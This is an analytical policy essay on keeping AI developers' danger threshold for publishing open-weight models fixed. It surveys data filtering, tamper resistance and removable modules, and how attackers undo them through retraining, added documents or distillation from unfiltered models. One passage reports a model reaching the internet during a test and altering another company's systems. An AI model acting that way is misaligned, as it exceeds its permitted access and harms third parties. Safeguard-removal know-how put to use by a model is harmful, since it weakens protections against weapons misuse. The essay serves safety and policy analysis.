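If attackers can restore 15 of those 20 points by retraining the model, the developer has gained only about five weeks. Even a permanent 20-point reduction only delays crossing the limit. To stay below it indefinitely, the developer would have to remove another 4 points every month.

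### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. Earlier safeguards changed the model after this stage, and attackers could undo them with a few hundred steps of retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning dangerous material during pretraining.

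Their filter first used a keyword list to flag documents with at least two suspicious terms, then a small classifier to judge which of these were really about the dangerous topics. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9% of the total. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full collection. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

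The researchers tested the models on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. When the filtered models could not compare the answer choices, they did no better than guessing. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

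This is a big improvement on a very weak record, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of retraining can run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used and its tests cost its makers more than $200,000.

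Later studies found that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. If filtering continued to have more effect in models hundreds of times larger, the reduction in danger could grow as models improved, which is what the developer in the example needs.

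Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. Most of the data needed for this is public.

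The cost of undoing the filter also rose with model size. If it rose in proportion, undoing the filter in a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000, a small part of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for an attacker on gpt-oss. The true figure could be far higher, because the cost rose much faster than size between two of the smaller models, and nobody has tested a model anywhere near a trillion parameters.

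Developers can add to filtering by training against the removed material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, interrupted pretraining at regular intervals for a step that made their model worse at predicting medical text. Attackers then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. That was a 20-fold increase, but still only 0.01% of what the model had seen in pretraining. The model was about a seventh the size of O'Brien's and the researchers measured recovery differently, so the token counts of the two studies aren't comparable. But both studies show that a safeguard can be many times better than earlier ones and still take very little retraining to undo.

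### Why OpenAI's cut made no clear difference

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way, to stop refusing, and then compared them. The two models were about equally good on general benchmarks, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the cut had worked, but it did about as well as o4-mini.

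The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little. If 1,000 documents explain a laboratory technique, removing half leaves 500, and a large model can learn the technique from those. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all such documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude from the research so far, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic. A model that knows the rest of a field can presumably work out some of what is missing.

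The comparison was also less precise. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that were nearly identical except for their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may have differed in other ways that hid a small effect. The comparison also tested only the halving. If o4-mini's data had gone through the same biosecurity filter, which OpenAI originally built for GPT-4o, it could not have detected any benefit from that filter.

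Wallace and colleagues suggest a more hopeful interpretation, which is that if leaving the text out made little difference, an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on it later. But that would also mean that leaving it out had not made the model safer.

The result is therefore weak evidence against thorough filtering, but better evidence that a company can truthfully say it filtered its data without having reduced the model's knowledge. Casper and colleagues complain that companies often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell a thorough filter from a mild one.

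### Training a model to resist modification

Another approach is to leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals harder to remove. A developer can simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that each attack achieves less. It can also train the model to scramble its processing of harmful topics, a technique called circuit breaking. If this approach worked, the developer could keep knowledge that doctors and security engineers need and have the model refuse only harmful requests.

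Attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of released weights have not worked well so far. Researchers often report that the defences they propose survive thousands of steps of retraining, but independent testers find that even the best fail after several hundred. One reason for the difference is that researchers choose the attacks and measurements when they test their own defences.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 21 open models against the same nine attacks. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist modification. For each combination of model and attack, the testers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general knowledge mostly intact. They scored how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model, including the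 five hardened ones, scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack against it.

These models were fairly small, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a high score shows only that a model complies with requests. A model that never learned the relevant biology could comply and still give useless answers. Filtering therefore currently offers more protection than resistant refusals, though a developer can use both.

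### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering has a commercial cost, because a vaccine company may want the virology that the developer removed. Offering versions with and without that knowledge would mean training two models. AE Studio, Judd Rosenblatt's company, has worked with two Anthropic researchers and an independent researcher on a cheaper method. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train one model with a removable module for each sensitive field.

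1. The developer sorts the training text into general material and sensitive fields, such as virology.
2. It adds a small extra module for each field to every layer of the model.
3. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns from the text, and the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time.
4. During some of the general training, a randomly chosen module is switched on, so that the shared part learns to work with or without it.
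5. Before release, the developer deletes the modules it doesn't want to publish.

A company could sell the complete model to vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the virology module. That would suit an American developer that wants to compete with Chinese open models but also earns money from closed ones.

The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in an 800-million-parameter model. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on that field, and the method needed only one training run, while filtering would have needed five. The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between the removed and retained fields widened as the models got larger.

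The method also works better than filtering when the text is incompletely labelled. When the researchers labelled only half of the text, the model without its modules predicted text from the removed fields about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the equivalent point was 85%, because the filter let all the unlabelled text through. Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which helps explain why even the lower figure is as high as 60%.

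There is less evidence on attackers. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens from each removed field, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtering. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the idea, has similar limits. Its experiments used models of at most 254 million parameters and removed harmless subjects such as Spanish.

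In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic mentioned the modular work as a possible way to make open models safer. The company has not announced an open model that uses it.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

All of these methods work best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they appear in only a small share of a model's training text. Filtering works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Much of what a weapon-maker would need to know about a particular virus probably consists of precise facts that few customers would miss.

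Hacking skill is spread much more widely. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, separates work on a software flaw into three phases. An analysis explains the flaw, a proof of concept shows it is real, for example by making the program crash, and an exploit uses it to break in. A defender needs the analysis and often the proof of concept to write and check a repair. A model that can do both has most of the skill needed to write the exploit, and it learned much of that skill from ordinary code.

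*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing a whole topic works poorly in cybersecurity because the same help can serve an attacker or a defender. Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive hacking.

The modular experiment included a cybersecurity module, but it doesn't settle this question. That module learned from academic papers, while the shared part of the model learned from ordinary program code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but the researchers didn't test whether it could still find a flaw in a program. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more relevant case. Moonshot left hacking data out of the model's training data, yet the company's own test found the model better at hacking than its predecessor.

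Hazardous biology is also hard to separate cleanly from harmless biology. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the two share the same technical vocabulary, including the notation for genetic sequences. Some of the most important skills are also general, such as finding mistakes in laboratory work. Weakness at this skill helped keep gpt-oss below High, but honest biologists want help with it too. A developer could remove what a model knows about dangerous viruses and still leave it able to explain why an experiment failed.

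Suppose the methods for removing dangerous capabilities lower a model's danger score by 20 points in biology but only 2 in hacking. The developer would then reach the biology limit five months later and the hacking limit two weeks later. Since a model has to stay below every limit to be released, the developer gains only two weeks.

### What attackers can put back

An attacker could supply the knowledge a filtered model lacks without retraining it, by giving it a folder of papers or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave filtered models the relevant summary with each question. The models did well because they could still read and reason about text they had never seen.

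O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. That is partly true, but a beginner may not understand the paper, and these models are especially good at explaining difficult texts. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find or that nobody has written down in one place.

Circuit breaking helped, since models trained that way often failed to use the summaries. But when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the summaries, none of the defences held, alone or in combination. To measure how much danger it has removed, a developer should therefore run its worst-case fine-tuning test with documents and search tools available.

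An unfiltered Chinese model remains available even after an American developer releases a safer one. In the example, suppose the best Chinese open model is at 95 in both usefulness and danger, and an American developer publishes one at 98 in usefulness and 78 in danger. Attackers can keep using the Chinese model, so the public still faces a danger of 95. The benefit is that the American release doesn't raise it to 98.

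Even that benefit depends on attackers being unable to combine the two models. An attacker who lacks suitable training text could ask the Chinese model to write it, then retrain the more capable American model on it. If that restored all 20 points, the attacker would have a model at 98 in danger that neither company had published. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues thought would be hard to assemble may be much easier to obtain once an unfiltered model of similar strength is free to download.

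## Whether incentives and rules can keep the threshold fixed

Nobody has yet shown that dangerous abilities can be kept out of a large open model once attackers retrain it. Until somebody does, a developer that wants to keep its release threshold fixed will sometimes have to withhold a model that would have won it users. Whether it will accept that loss depends on what its rivals do and on what governments punish or pay for.

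### Why two developers might both release

Suppose two developers each have a model slightly above the danger level at which they used to stop releasing weights, and each can release the weights or withhold them. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the developers, not for the public. Developer A's number comes first.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
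| A withholds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B withholds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by withholding. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had withheld.

A penalty of 2 for releasing a model above the threshold makes withholding the better choice whatever the other developer does. If the other withholds, releasing now earns 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from withholding. If the other releases, releasing earns 0 instead of 2, which is less than the 1 from withholding. Without a penalty, releasing earns exactly 1 more than withholding in either case, so any penalty above 1 would work if developers were certain to incur it. But if they expect to escape it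 half the time, a penalty of 2 lowers their payoff by only 1 on average, which cancels the gain from releasing.

The payoffs in this example fit developers that want the market for open models, such as Meta or Reflection AI, but they don't fit every company. Anthropic would probably lose sales by publishing the weights of its best model, so it may prefer to withhold them even without a penalty for releasing them.

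Developers that face the choice repeatedly might also restrain each other. Suppose each withholds until the other releases, and from then on both always release. A developer that breaks the arrangement raises its payoff by 1 in that round and lowers it by 1 in every later round. If it values each round at least half as much as the one before, it gains nothing overall by breaking the arrangement. But each developer must be able to tell when the other has crossed the threshold, and the punishment is to release more dangerous weights, which also harms the public.

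Now suppose that B is a Chinese developer that the penalty doesn't cover. B releases, because that is still its best choice. A gets 1 by withholding and 0 by releasing, so the penalty still keeps A below the threshold. But A's payoff has fallen from 3 to 1, and attackers can download B's model. Without the penalty, A could get 2 by releasing. A therefore has a reason to lobby against the penalty, and can truthfully add that it hasn't kept dangerous weights off the internet, so the government may not keep it.

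That political pressure could be strong even when Chinese developers are well behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing AI development, and says nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the fear of losing matters more than benchmarks, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against limits. The essay is about the speed of development, but a politician could use the same argument against a penalty for publishing weights.

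### When one mistake is enough

Developers can also release a dangerous model because they wrongly believe it is safe. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general form of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

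Suppose ten developers each have an equally dangerous model and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 65%. With 20 developers, it would be about 88%. To bring the chance for ten developers down to 10%, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 1%.

Developers use many of the same tests, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous release would be only 10%. The true figure probably lies between 10% and the figure for fully independent mistakes. But one mistake can also lead to others, because it raises the baseline for any developer that considers only marginal risk.

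An outside tester would help if every developer needed its approval. If the tester also missed 10% of dangerous models, independently of the developers, each developer's chance of a mistaken release would fall from 10% to 1%, and the chance of at least one mistaken release from 65% to about 10%. A developer that could skip the test would still have a 10% chance of a mistaken release.

### What the rules require in December 2026

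None of the main American or European measures fixes a level of danger above which a developer must withhold weights.

| Measure | Status | Effect on the release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review following the June 2026 executive order | Voluntary; reportedly exempts open weights | Slightly rewards release |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Neither fixes it nor rewards release |
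| California and New York laws | California's in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 | Neither, but expose changes in a company's own threshold |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Neither, though regulators can act against a model |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Neither |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Advanced in Congress in September 2026 | Rewards release |
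| House report on Chinese open models | Recommendations from November 2026 | Rewards release |

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing high-risk frontier models before deployment (Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, *The Wire China*). In August, three people familiar with the framework said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). They noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. Nine days later, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, which came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at hacking.

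The administration generally supports open models because they give startups a dependable and cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Competition with China is another reason. Both are good reasons to want American open models, but they don't explain why a startup would be better off with an untested one.

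MacCarthy uses Meta to show what is wrong with the exemption. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for that plan to reduce the testing the newer model needs. If anything, the model needs more, because Meta can't switch off a downloaded copy.

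MacCarthy calls the review voluntary "in name only," because the government can threaten companies that don't cooperate, for example with export controls. The June restrictions took Fable offline. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access and couldn't check every user's nationality. If companies fear similar treatment, the exemption is a larger reward for release than it would be if they could easily decline the review.

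The administration has not made open weights a formal priority in every strategy. Its August strategy for national security technology names 15 critical areas but does not mention open weights, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could notice a company ignoring its own threshold, which outsiders often can't do. But the company can change that threshold, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

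State law does more to make such changes visible. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers both open and closed models, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company could still raise its threshold to match a Chinese model, but it would have to publish the new version of its safety framework and its reasons within 30 days, as the law requires for any important change to the framework.

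California's law also partly avoids the moving baseline. A developer may disregard the risk from information its model gives out only if similar information is already public from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. The developer must therefore still count the risk from information that people can otherwise get only from Kimi K3. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

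The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks. The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These rules apply to Chinese developers too. The EU can therefore stop a dangerous release, but a withdrawal doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

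The EU has not set a fixed danger level, however. The law defines the most serious capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The presumption based on training compute is more stable, but training compute doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

A federal law could replace some of the state rules. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. They could face fines of up to $1 million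 a day for each violation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that they would have to report serious safety incidents and that CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years.

The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to develop a weapon. The definition sets the size of the harm, but each company decides which capabilities could cause it and what to do about them. A company that wanted to publish a more dangerous model could presumably rewrite its plan first and avoid the penalty.

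The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is mainly about who uses American models. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard and reports that the bill promotes "qualified" open models. The law could help hold the threshold in place if "qualified" required a model to stay below a fixed danger level, but if the word mainly requires a model to be American, the law makes release more attractive.

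The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report in November. They said the United States lacks an open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance customers want. They proposed a national programme to create one, with public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal purchases and legal access to frontier models for training. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls the programme one of the committees' best ideas, because attempts to slow Chinese developers have not worked as well as hoped.

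The committees also warn that people can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American model of similar strength could have the same weakness. Shared testing facilities would make that easier to detect, but the programme would protect the threshold only if models that failed the tests lost government support.

Another of the committees' proposals could ease the pressure to match Chinese models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the committees want to ban Chinese-developed models from federal computer systems and federal contract work, building on an October order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies. An American open model wouldn't have to beat Kimi K3 to win customers who weren't allowed to use K3. The ban wouldn't affect attackers, but it would give American developers some income that didn't depend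 on leading the rankings.

### Making release depend on a test

A mandatory test would work like the penalty in the example if developers could not release a model that failed it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes such a test as a condition of entering the American market, much as MacCarthy does. The test would cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and regulators could remove a model later if they found a flaw.

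Open weights can't be removed from private machines after release, so the tester has to find any danger beforehand. The tester would need to retrain the model as an attacker might and compare the result with a danger level set in advance. If the law instead had the tester check whether the model was more dangerous than a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3, the legal threshold would rise as more dangerous Chinese models were released.

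The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones (CNAS 2026). It wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. These assessments would help defenders prepare, and could stop American companies from exaggerating what a rival model can do to justify releasing their own. But if an assessment confirmed that a Chinese model was dangerous, companies could cite it to justify a release. The assessments would therefore help keep the threshold fixed only if the rules barred companies from using a rival's dangerous model as a justification.

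China already checks models before release, though for different reasons. According to Just Security, a developer must show China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, that a model meets its rules on political and other content before offering it to the Chinese public. Beijing would therefore find it hard to object in principle to testing as a condition of market access. It might still refuse to let an American agency do the testing, and in Just Security's view a neutral international agency would eventually be better.

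### Paying for weights that pass

A government can also reward restraint. In the payoff example, suppose the Chinese developer releases and the American government pays its own developer 2 for staying below the threshold. Restraint then earns 3, while releasing a dangerous model earns 2. Restraint is better by 1, as it was under the penalty, so the reward deters release just as strongly. But the developer ends up with 3 instead of 1, so it has much less reason to lobby against the policy.

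Hedlin proposes a similar measure, an advance market commitment. The government would publish objective criteria for performance and safety, then promise a fixed sum to American developers whose open models met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. Some developers of open models struggle to raise money because investors see little profit in weights that anyone can have for free, and a promised payment would give those investors a reason to fund development.

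If the programme defined good performance as beating the newest Chinese model, it would face the same problem as the plan to lead just below the danger level. The government could avoid this by asking for a fixed level of useful work, such as answering routine questions about benefits accurately on an agency's own computers. A model could meet that standard without being the world's best open model.

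A payment would also influence some companies more than others. A startup that couldn't otherwise afford to train its next model would have a strong reason to pass the test. Amazon and Nvidia hope to earn money from cloud services and chips when people use open models, so a federal prize might matter less to them. A penalty or a mandatory test would be harder for them to ignore.

Hedlin also proposes that some federal agencies favor secure American open models over closed ones when they buy AI. This could expand the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes open-weight models. He also suggests that closed developers sell distillation rights, so that American open developers could legally train on the answers of the best closed models. The House committees' proposal for legal access to frontier models has a similar aim.

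A seller of distillation rights could leave out answers about viruses and exploits, so that the buyer's model would improve at ordinary work without learning much dangerous biology. But a model that learns to program from a frontier model will probably learn some hacking as well. Cheap access to frontier answers could therefore bring American open models to the danger level sooner, and someone would still have to test the finished model.

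### What liability can and cannot do

A law could instead make developers pay for harm that their weights help cause. In theory, this would penalize harmful releases without requiring a regulator to decide in advance exactly where the danger begins. A careful developer would pay less on average than a careless one, and insurers might demand their own tests.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $100 billion in damage, for an expected harm of $1 billion. A company worth $2 billion can lose at most that much, so its expected cost is $20 million, or 2% of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance could increase the amount available to victims, but few insurers would want to cover a catastrophe of that size.

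Courts could also end up comparing a release with the Chinese models already available. A victim would usually have to show that the release caused the harm, and the developer could answer that the attacker would otherwise have used a Chinese model. That answer would become more convincing as the available Chinese models improved, making liability a weaker deterrent. Congress could prevent this by legislating that the availability of another model is no defence. The victim would still have to prove which model the attacker had used, which can be difficult once people have modified and renamed the weights.

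Liability is therefore more useful for smaller, traceable harms, such as those caused by a model that a company publishes knowing it will attack other people's systems. For pandemics or attacks on many hospitals, testing models before release would protect the public better than suing developers afterwards.

### An agreement with China

An agreement could extend the penalty to Chinese developers. In the payoff table, each side gets 3 if both withhold and 2 if both release, so both would gain from agreeing to withhold. Loke and Casper argued in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for such an agreement. Anyone can download the weights and test them, so neither government has to trust the other's inspectors. Both governments also want open models to succeed, and a major attack using one could turn the public against them in both countries.

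Mutual restraint could last because each side could check whether the other had kept its promise. But it would usually discover a violation only after attackers could download the weights too. A stronger agreement would have developers give the weights to testers in both countries before publication. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks after presenting it, which suggests that a short delay is commercially bearable. Developers would still worry that a rival might copy their models during testing.

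Loke and Casper want the American and Chinese governments to start with a technical working group that shares concerns and good practice, and could later develop common standards and perhaps red lines. They point out that Chinese regulators have already urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more carefully, and that a research institute close to the government tested 15 open programming models for misuse and other risks. These steps suggest interest in the same dangers, but not agreement on how dangerous a model must be before developers withhold its weights.

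Beijing may also value release more than the payoff table assumes. Loke and Casper write that Chinese policymakers see open models as a way to modernise industry and weaken the effect of American chip controls. If so, Beijing would want something in return for limiting release. American officials might be tempted to present an attempt to slow Chinese companies as a safety standard, or Beijing might suspect them of it. The dialogue that the two governments agreed to hold in September has so far focused on testing practices and warnings about incidents, not on a shared release threshold.

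### Small developers, captured regulators and enforcement abroad

Testing takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If a full set of tests cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, but a quarter of the revenue of one earning $20 million. A startup might stop publishing weights even if its models were harmless, leaving customers with fewer suppliers.

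The $500 million revenue limit in the Great American AI Act is meant to avoid this, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and would have been exempt, yet in 2026 it published the best open model for hacking. A rule based on what a model can do would work better. Every developer could run a cheap first test, and only models with worrying results would need the full set of tests. Public testing facilities could pay for some of the testing, so that a startup with a dangerous model would have no financial excuse to skip it.

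Large closed developers might also use the rules to keep out competitors. They know more about testing than almost anyone and would strongly influence a body such as the industry-run regulator that Demis Hassabis has proposed. If they set the danger level low enough, they could stop open rivals from releasing weights while still selling access to stronger models themselves. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* warns that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure.

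The danger is real, but companies that profit from open models also have influence. Nvidia's campaign seems to have helped keep open models out of the federal review. The Straits Times reported that the president and vice-president stepped in when Nvidia's board was deciding whether to bring Jensen Huang back as chief executive in November, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models. A regulator could be too strict because of OpenAI or too lenient because of Nvidia. Publishing the danger level and the test methods before any company submitted a model would make both kinds of influence easier to detect.

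The objection about enforcement abroad is harder to answer. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says an American ban would stop legitimate companies while attackers abroad simply downloaded the weights. MacCarthy replies that American law can reach the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that rent out the computers needed to run them. He argues that a ban would drive dangerous weights underground, where fewer people would find them. He compares a ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which some people also break.

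His answer is most convincing for the largest models, which few people can run without renting powerful computers. It is less convincing for a small model such as GLM-5.3-Flash, which would be easier to run privately, or for servers abroad, which American law can't easily reach.

However, weak enforcement abroad doesn't prevent the United States from keeping its own developers' threshold fixed by law. Meta, Amazon and OpenAI have offices, bank accounts and customers in America, so they would find it hard to escape an American penalty. The public would still be exposed to dangerous weights published elsewhere. Congress would have to keep the law in force while American companies lost users and attackers used Chinese models. It would face the most pressure to relax the threshold when a Chinese developer had just crossed it.
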